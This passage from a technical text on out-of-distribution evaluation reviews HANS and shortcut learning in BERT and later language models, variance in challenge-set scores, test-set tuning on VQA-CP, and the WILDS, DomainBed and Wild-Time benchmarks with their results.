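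McCoy and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which was to add 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set. None of these pairs were in the test, and they enlarged the training set by about 8%. Before this, BERT got only 4% to 16% of the non-entailed pairs right in each part of HANS. Afterward it scored 100% on every part, while its MNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM did equally well on HANS. DA, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

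BERT could have achieved its perfect score by memorizing 30 sentence patterns. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each of which left six patterns out of training and tested BERT on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on some of the omitted patterns, with an example of each.

| Type left out of training | Does it follow? | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and 24 other types |
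|---|---|---|---|
| The judge thanked the artist → The artist thanked the judge | no | 0 | 100 |
| The lawyer that helped the actor saw the doctor → The actor saw the doctor | no | 1 | 93 |
| Probably the judge slept → The judge slept | no | 8 | 84 |
| The doctor heard the actor left → The doctor heard the actor | no | 2 | 10 |
| The judge was thanked by the artist → The judge thanked the artist | no | 0 | 0 |
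| The judge was thanked by the artist → The artist thanked the judge | yes | 100 | 0 |
| Because the actor slept, the judge left → The actor slept | yes | 100 | 3 |

BERT learned to handle some types of sentence pair it had not trained on, such as those with swapped subjects and objects. On others it replaced one shortcut with another. When the added training pairs left out the entailed passives, every passive premise in them had the label "non-entailment", and BERT apparently learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence. When they left out the non-entailed passives instead, BERT labeled all of those as entailed.

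BERT's accuracy averaged 64% across all 30 types when each was scored in the experiment that left it out of training. BERT scored 55% when trained on MNLI alone and 100% when trained on every type, so most of its gain on HANS depended on having seen the same patterns. The 64% is a harsh measure, though, because some training pairs looked like the missing ones but had the opposite answer.

McCoy and colleagues also used a test by Dasgupta and colleagues, which consists of comparisons. For example, "The cat is not calmer than the dog" does not imply "The dog is not calmer than the cat". HANS has no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Training on the 30,000 pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

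### Swapping subjects and objects

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested the earlier suspicion that BERT already represents sentence structure but that training on MNLI does little to make it use that information. If so, training on a few examples of one structure should improve its answers on many others.

They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, so that "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage". They then paired each original sentence with its swapped version as a new training example labeled "neutral". Some of these labels are wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer. MNLI accuracy still stayed at 84%.

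The table shows what 1,215 swapped pairs did to BERT's accuracy on HANS, in percent.

| Part of HANS | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96 | 77 | 28 | 73 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 85 | 5 | 23 |
| Constituent | 99 | 97 | 13 | 18 |

Adding 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, was enough to bring accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to 71%. Accuracy also rose on pairs that were not swaps, from 41% to 89% on pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", and from 33% to 83% on similar pairs with a relative clause. Training on pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so BERT was not just reacting to strange sentences.

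The gains on non-entailed examples are larger than the overall improvement, because BERT also began to reject more hypotheses that do follow. Averaging accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed halves of each part corrects for this. The average rose from 62% to 75% on lexical overlap, but by only about two points on the other two parts. On passives it fell from about 50% to 40%, because accuracy rose from 1% to 13% on the non-entailed examples but dropped from 100% to 67% on the entailed ones. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had the information it needed for relative clauses and prepositional phrases but may lack it for passives.

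### Rare counterexamples in the training data

Larger pretrained models did better on HANS without any added pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They also trained the models on QQP, a large set of question pairs from Quora, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives accuracy in percent. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on ten times as much text.

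| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

MNLI contains a few pairs like the non-entailed ones in HANS. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, while McCoy and colleagues had counted 261. To see whether the models learned from these pairs, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not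 have this effect.

So pretraining helped these models learn from a few hundred rare examples in their task data that other models effectively ignored, rather than teaching them to handle sentences unlike anything in that data. HANS therefore partly measures how well a model learns from rare training examples, which makes it less out-of-distribution than it first appears. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that an image network could cope with noise when just a small share of its training pictures were noisy.

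Models also learn slowly from rare examples. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually stop after three or four passes. Tu and colleagues trained for 20, which is probably the main reason they got 62.5% on HANS from BERT base, compared with about 55% in the original HANS study.

The gains on HANS barely appeared on PAWS, even though both tests target word overlap. From BERT base to RoBERTa large, accuracy rose by 14.6 points on HANS but by only 3.4 on PAWS, less than the variation between runs of RoBERTa large. QQP has only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples of each test, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, more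 than twice as many as in HANS, and their structure is more complex.

### Training against a known shortcut

If a few counterexamples account for most of the improvement, training can give them more weight. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, started with a deliberately shallow classifier. For HANS, it used only measures of word similarity, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They then used its predictions in four ways to train the main model.

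Reweighting gives each training pair a weight of 1 − b, where b is the probability that the shallow classifier assigns to the correct label. Suppose this classifier gives 90% to "entailment" for any pair with complete overlap and 5% to each of the other labels. Among these pairs, an entailed one has a weight of 0.10 and a neutral one has a weight of 0.95, so the pair the classifier gets wrong counts 9.5 times as much.

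The bias product instead combines the two models' probabilities during training:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{p_j\,b_j}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}$$

where $p_j$ is the main model's probability for label j and $b_j$ is the shallow classifier's. If the main model gives each label one third, the combined probability of "entailment" for a pair with complete overlap is already 90%. The main model has little to gain by learning to detect overlap, since the shallow classifier does that already. On a neutral pair with the same overlap, the combined probability of the right label is only 5%, and training pushes the main model hard to correct it. After training, researchers discard the shallow classifier and use the main model alone.

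The learned mixture replaces $b_j$ with $b_j^{\,g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is a number the main model learns for each example that sets how much weight the shallow classifier gets. The main model can set $g(x)$ to zero and go back to using the shortcut, so a fourth version adds a penalty that discourages this.

Clark and colleagues applied the same four methods to other tasks with known shortcuts. In VQA-CP, a model answers questions about pictures, and the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test. TriviaQA-CP tests a model on questions about places after training it only on other questions. The scores are percentages, with partial credit for SQuAD answers. The main model was BERT for MNLI and HANS and an older design for the other tests.

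| Training | MNLI | HANS | VQA-CP | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Bias product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 39.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| Learned mixture | 84.3 | 64.0 | 48.7 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Learned mixture with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 47.8 |

Reweighting was the best method on HANS but made little difference on the other three challenge sets, and slightly lowered two of the scores. Choosing a method by its HANS score would therefore have led to the wrong choice for those three sets.

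The learned mixture with a penalty helped on every out-of-distribution test, but this evidence is weaker because Clark and colleagues, as they acknowledge, used test-set scores to choose the strength of the penalty separately for each task. The method also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9. All four methods require someone who already knows the shortcut to build a new shallow classifier for each task.

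Even within HANS, improvement on one heuristic may not extend to the others. In published results collected by Min and colleagues, HUBERT, a model designed to use sentence structure, scored 70% on non-entailed overlap pairs, compared with 28% for ordinary BERT. But it scored only 4% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and 11% on non-entailed constituent pairs, slightly worse than BERT. The method with the best overall score, 74%, gives more weight to difficult training examples. It scored 82%, 41% and 61% on the same three kinds of pairs.

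### Differences between training runs

Many of these comparisons are less certain than they look, because the same model can perform very differently on HANS from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which chooses the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

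| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Non-entailed constituent pairs | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The BERT that scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original study was a single run, and another run might have scored above 60%. MNLI scores differ by at most 1.2 points between runs, so a researcher can hardly use them to pick the better one. The runs also seem to have reached different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on overlap pairs and the runs that failed on them lie in separate basins of the training loss,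 so moving from the weights of a good run to those of a bad one means passing through networks that do worse on the training task.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, so one might expect its scores to be very stable. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why they are not. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the accuracy A across runs is then

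$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

for N examples. The first sum shrinks as the test grows. The second does not if a run tends to get the same examples right or wrong together, and pairs from one HANS template do exactly that.

For BERT, the standard deviation of the HANS score was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if the examples had been independent. The variance was thus over 200 times larger than independent examples would give, which makes HANS about as stable as a test of 130 independent pairs. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 0.24 points and would have been 0.18 with independent examples. Challenge sets written by people or taken from real texts were mostly more stable than those generated by programs.

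With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same method will differ by up to about four points in 19 out of 20 comparisons. The learned mixture's gain of 1.6 points on HANS could therefore easily be luck if it came from one run of each method. With ten runs of each, the four-point margin would shrink to about 1.3 points for the difference between their averages. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs on HANS.

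Differences in baseline scores between studies add to the problem. Ordinary BERT base has an overall HANS score of about 55% in the original study, 57% on average over the 100 runs, and 62% in the work of Clark and colleagues. If researchers take their baseline from the original study but train their own model with different settings, they could report a gain of seven points that their method did not cause.

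### When researchers aim at the test

Choosing which saved version of a model to keep can also raise its HANS score. Zhou and colleagues used most of HANS to choose among saved versions of BERT and tested on the rest. The chosen versions averaged 64.3%, compared with 61.6% for versions chosen by MNLI accuracy with the same training. A researcher who checks HANS during development can therefore gain almost three points without any new method.

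VQA-CP is a new split of an earlier dataset of questions about pictures. In the earlier dataset, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can often answer correctly without using the picture. For VQA-CP, the questions were sorted into 65 types by their opening words, then grouped by type and answer, and each group was put into either the training set or the test set. The common answers to a type of question in training are therefore rare in the test, and a model that relies on the question alone does badly.

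In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) point out that the answers in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. For example, a type of question usually answered "yes" in training is usually answered "no" in the test. Most methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing this, directly or indirectly. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set.

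To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built methods that could never be useful. One picks answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequency in training. If 900 training questions of some type have the answer "yes" and 100 have "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. Another rules out the answer that an ordinary model scores highest. Simple methods like these beat the best published results on some types of question.

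They call this an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The learned mixture's 13-point gain on VQA-CP may have the same problem, because its shallow classifier uses the question types that the dataset's makers used to divide the data, and Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test set.

Researchers usually reported accuracy on ordinary data too, which should have exposed such tricks. It did not, because they first retrained the model on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" are more evenly balanced and a method that learns to avoid common answers does little harm. Teney and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly when the model trained on VQA-CP is instead tested on questions with the same mix of answers as its own training data.

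HANS is better protected against simple inversion, since a model that always answers "non-entailment" scores only 50%. But its templates are public, so a method can still exploit them. Checking the effect on other measures is a partial safeguard, but in the review by Roth and colleagues, only 48 of the 62 papers that tried to improve an extra measure did this.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

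Recent general-purpose language models don't fail on HANS as BERT did, since even GPT-4o, from 2024, got most of the pairs right. But fine-tuning on MNLI can still produce the same failure. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o and smaller models, Min and colleagues report that their fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that answers this way can't score above about 55%.

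They also gave the fine-tuned models graphs that represent each sentence's meaning, such as who did what to whom. With both the text and the graphs, the models answered "non-entailment" for about 87% of HANS pairs. Since only half the pairs are non-entailed, their accuracy could be at most about 63%, and they had mostly switched from one default answer to the other. A score on the non-entailed half alone would have looked like a large improvement.

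A more promising approach is to state the rule in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI together with a plain statement of the task's underlying principle. This raised accuracy on HANS for both, mostly on non-entailed pairs. The researchers did not use HANS to choose between model versions, so the gain does not come from tuning on the test.

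Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide broader evidence about current models. They removed all the nouns from test pairs, which often leaves too little for a person to judge, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, one third for three labels. A model that falls from 90% to 62% keeps about half of its advantage. On MNLI, models that answer directly kept 36% to 72%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues, they kept only 14% to 29%.

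A model might do well on damaged MNLI pairs because it saw the originals during pretraining, or because the damaged text still contains clues to the answer. To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitate MNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known clues, such as "not" in contradictions. The table gives percentages for six of the eight language models.

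| Model | Accuracy, MNLI style | Accuracy, without clues | Advantage kept without nouns, MNLI style | Advantage kept without nouns, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 |

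All eight models kept more of their advantage on pairs in MNLI's style than on other pairs. None of the models could have seen these pairs before, so memorization cannot explain the difference. When the damage left only nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs. The models evidently use the clues when other information is missing.

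The models do not depend on these clues, though. On intact pairs without them, all eight were right 93% to 98% of the time. A model can thus be able to use a shortcut and still do the task without it, and we cannot tell this from its MNLI score. The 93% to 98% may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the study removed ambiguous pairs by keeping only those on which the human labels matched the intended answer. The result is also weak evidence about the heuristics in HANS, since the new pairs avoid clues within the hypothesis but were not designed to make word overlap misleading.

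GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, applies the idea behind HANS to mathematics. It turns school word problems into templates and changes the names and numbers, so that a remembered answer no longer works. One version adds an irrelevant remark containing a number, which catches models that use every number they find. The published drops in accuracy were measured on models from 2024 and earlier, so they are not evidence about the models of late 2026. New tests of this kind also need the precaution that Zhou and colleagues recommend for HANS. A model may get a thousand variants of one problem all right or all wrong, so many different problems are more informative than many versions of a few.

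## How WILDS measures shifts met in use

Researchers made the examples in ImageNet-C and HANS to test particular weaknesses. A hospital that buys a tumour detector faces a broader problem, because its patients, equipment and laboratory methods may all differ from those that produced the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which such differences arise in real applications.

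| Dataset | What a model predicts | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | whether a piece of tissue contains a tumour | the hospital |
| iWildCam | the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera | the camera |
| RxRx1 | the genetic treatment that cells received | the batch of experiments |
| OGB-MolPCBA | how a molecule behaves in 128 laboratory tests | the molecule's basic structure |
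| GlobalWheat | where the heads of wheat are in a picture of a field | the country |
| CivilComments | whether an online comment is toxic | the group of people it mentions |
| FMoW | how people use a building or piece of land, from a satellite image | the year and the world region |
| PovertyMap | the wealth of an area, from a satellite image | the country, and whether the area is urban |
| Amazon | the star rating that goes with a review | the reviewer |
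| Py150 | the next piece of a computer program | the software project |

A domain is a group of examples with something in common, such as all the slides from one hospital. If $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training and test distributions are two mixtures of the same domains:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

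where the weights q give each domain's share. In domain generalization, the test domains have a weight of zero in training, and the score is usually an average over the test data. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but perhaps rarely, and the score is the model's result on its worst domain. Some datasets combine the two. FMoW tests models on later years and scores the worst region. The differences between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues also changed the year, so testing each shift separately would have missed them.

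### Tumours in a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, with ten microscope slides from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into square patches and kept equal numbers with and without tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Researchers train models on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, use patches from a fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and test the models on 85,054 patches from the fifth.

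A network trained in the ordinary way (ERM, which minimizes the average error on the training data) averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Earlier work suggests that these hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, which laboratories do to make its structure visible.

The 70.3% was measured under an unusually difficult shift. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. The thousands of test patches come from only ten slides at that one hospital, so they give little evidence of how accuracy varies between hospitals. Accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well at all five hospitals, but scores at the first four did not reliably predict which runs would. Submissions to the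 public leaderboard therefore need ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of the other datasets.

### Toxic comments about different groups

CivilComments has about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten paid workers judged whether each comment was toxic. Workers also marked whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. Koh and colleagues placed all comments on the same article in the same split, with 269,038 comments for training and 133,782 for testing.

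WILDS forms 16 overlapping test groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Separating toxic from non-toxic comments matters because a model could have the same overall accuracy for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse in comments about the other.

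An ordinary model was right on 92.2% of all comments but on only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Many of its mistakes were missed toxic comments. For example, it identified 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, so a model can keep its average error low by rarely predicting "toxic". When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group rose to 69.2%, while the average fell to 89.8%. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the imbalance between the two labels rather than from the identities themselves.

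Accuracy still differed between identities in a similar model trained to balance its losses on the two labels. It correctly classified 92.6% of harmless comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people.

### What to compare the test score with

A model's score on its own training domains is the obvious comparison, but the test domains may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for example, and closely packed heads are harder to tell apart. Let $S_{A\to B}$ be the score of a model trained on distribution A and tested on B, with R for the training distribution and T for the test distribution. The observed drop then has two parts:

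$$S_{R\to R}-S_{R\to T}=\underbrace{(S_{R\to R}-S_{T\to T})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{(S_{T\to T}-S_{R\to T})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

Only the second part measures harm from the shift. Measuring it requires a model trained on the test domains, which rarely have enough labelled data. Where they can, Koh and colleagues replace some of the training data with a similar amount of test data, then test the model on the remaining test data.

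In GlobalWheat, a model trained on pictures of European fields scored 77.1% on other European pictures and 49.6% on half of the test pictures, all of which come from other continents. A model trained with the other half in place of some European pictures scored 63.3% on the same test pictures. By this estimate, the shift accounts for 13.7 points of the 27.5-point drop, and harder pictures account for the rest. The shift may account for more, because a model trained only on the test regions might score above 63.3%.

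Comparing accuracy on the training and test distributions can also make a shift look too small. In RxRx1, accuracy was 35.9% on the training batches and 29.9% on new ones, a drop of 6 points. Adding test batches to the training data raised accuracy on the new batches to 39.8%, so the shift lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The first comparison understates the shift because the test batches contain more of the cell type that models classify most accurately.

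For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into training, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. That gain is about half the 23-point gap between training and test hospitals. One slide may be too few to learn the new hospital's staining, in which case the gain underestimates the effect of the shift. But the 93.2% for the training hospitals is probably inflated, because it comes from patches on the same slides that the network trained on.

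No single comparison was practical for all ten datasets, so the table gives the comparison Koh and colleagues used for each dataset in their main results. Scores are percentages except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

| Dataset and measure | In-distribution comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, average F1 over species | same cameras as in training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
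| Camelyon17, accuracy | same hospitals as in training | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | test batches added to training | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | random split of all molecules | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | test fields added to training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | test years added to training | 48.6 | 32.3 |
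| PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural | test countries added to training | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon, reviewer at the 10th percentile | average over all reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150, class and method names | same projects as in training | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The sizes of these gaps are not comparable. For iWildCam, the simple comparison is reasonable because Koh and colleagues assigned hundreds of cameras to training and testing at random, so neither set should be much harder. For CivilComments and Amazon, they compare an average with a low result from the same range, so there would be a gap even without any shift. If a model's true accuracy were 72% for every Amazon reviewer and each had 75 test reviews, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would have a measured accuracy of about 65% by chance alone.

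### Datasets chosen because shift hurts

Every gap in the table is large because Koh and colleagues included only real shifts that substantially lower performance and left out several that did not.

One of these came from driving videos, and the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, were in view. A model trained on a mixture of daytime and other pictures scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daytime. In a shift from New York to California, accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. Earlier studies of the same videos had found larger drops in performance when models had to draw a box around each object or outline it, so how much a shift hurts performance can depend on the task as well as the data.

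Time had little effect on how well models performed on Amazon reviews. Koh and colleagues trained one model on reviews from 2000 to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2018, and tested both on the later years. The model trained on older reviews scored at most 1.1 points lower than the other in any year.

A third case shows that a large difference between groups need not come from a shift. Koh and colleagues trained a model on New York police stop-and-frisk records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They set the model to find 60% of all weapons. Of the pedestrians it flagged, 36% of those who were white and 13.5% of those who were Black were carrying one. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not raise the figure for that group, which became 13.1%. The police records for Black pedestrians apparently contained less information about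 who had a weapon, perhaps because of biased policing.

Koh and colleagues also required that a model could plausibly learn to handle the shift. They left out a genetics dataset partly because no model they trained could fit all its cell types at once, even with training data from each.

WILDS therefore shows that shifts can seriously reduce performance in many applications, but not how often they do. The average of its ten performance gaps would not predict the loss at a new hospital or with a new camera. The StreetView tests of shopfronts gave a similar mix of large and small losses.

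### Training methods that use domain labels

WILDS datasets come with labels that say which hospital, camera or reviewer each training example came from. Koh and colleagues tested three methods that use these labels. CORAL penalizes a network if the means and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst training domain:

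$$\min_f\ \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The table gives out-of-distribution scores on the same measures as before.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
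| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all beat ERM on CivilComments, but mostly because they also used balanced training data. Sampling equally from four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity, gave 66.2% alone, and adding the CORAL or IRM penalty barely changed the result. Group DRO reached 70.0%, only 0.8 points above the 69.2% from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. On the other datasets, the only improvement over ERM was CORAL's small gain on iWildCam.

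Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion on older image datasets. They suspected that many published gains came from inconsistent conditions, since researchers had used different networks, tuning and training pictures. Their test system, DomainBed, compares nine methods under the same conditions on seven datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, repeating the whole study three times with new random choices.

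With a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, ERM beat the best published results on the four datasets where the two were compared. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy on the style left out of training averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. Under equal conditions, no method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one percentage point. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

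| Method | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixup | 77.7 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| DANN | 78.7 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 77.2 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

DANN learns features that make it hard for a second network to tell which domain a picture came from. Mixup trains on blends of pictures from different domains. It gained 1.5 points on Office-Home, which has household and office objects in several styles, but lost 1.6 on DomainNet, which also mixes styles such as photographs and sketches. A researcher who tested Mixup on only one of these datasets could have reported a success or a failure, depending on which one they used.

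How researchers choose a method's settings can matter more than which method they use. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is a clue to its label, but the link between colour and label changes in the test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they used held-out data from the training domains, both scored about 52%. IRM can evidently produce a better model, but researchers can't tell from the training domains which settings will do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

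In DomainBed, validating on held-out data from the training domains gave better results than leaving out one training domain at a time to imitate the test. Koh and colleagues found that validating on a separate domain worked as well or better for WILDS. They suggest this may be because WILDS generally has many more domains than DomainBed, whose domains are very different from each other.

### Adding unlabelled data

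A new hospital usually has plenty of slides that no pathologist has labelled. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, drawing them from the test domains where possible. They kept the labelled data and the measures unchanged.

Noisy Student trains a model on the labelled data, uses it to label the unlabelled data, trains a new model on both and repeats. FixMatch also trains a model on its own labels but updates them throughout training. SwAV first learns from the unlabelled pictures by sorting them into clusters, so that altered copies of the same picture end up together. DANN, as used in this comparison, trains a model to produce indistinguishable features for labelled and unlabelled pictures.

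| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no unlabelled data | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.49 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 0.45 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 0.30 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.33 |

SwAV nearly closed the gap on Camelyon17, where it scored 92.3% on the training hospitals, but it did worse than ERM on iWildCam. It also scored below ERM on PovertyMap, though the difference is within the variation between runs. FixMatch did worse than ERM on all four datasets, although it did very well when Sagawa and colleagues tested it on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches. They suspect that FixMatch generalizes worse because it updates its labels so quickly.

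Sagawa and colleagues altered the training images, including their colours, which raised ERM's score on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. The colour changes resemble differences in staining, so this simple technique happened to match the shift. All three methods in the original WILDS study had lowered the score. The same alterations made no difference on PovertyMap. As with corruptions, the gain depends largely on whether the altered training images resemble the test images.

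The added pictures contain far more useful information than these methods extracted. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with ERM, using the correct labels for those pictures, its score rose to 58.7% on FMoW and 44.0% on iWildCam.

### Shifts over time

*Wild-Time* (2022) is a similar benchmark in which models train on earlier data and predict later cases. Yao, Choi and colleagues also selected datasets with clear drops in performance, preferring gradual drops. The table compares ERM with two of the 12 other methods they tested. EWC trains on one period after another while limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier periods. CORAL-T applies CORAL to overlapping windows of time. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for deaths in hospital, where 100 means the model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived, and 50 is chance.

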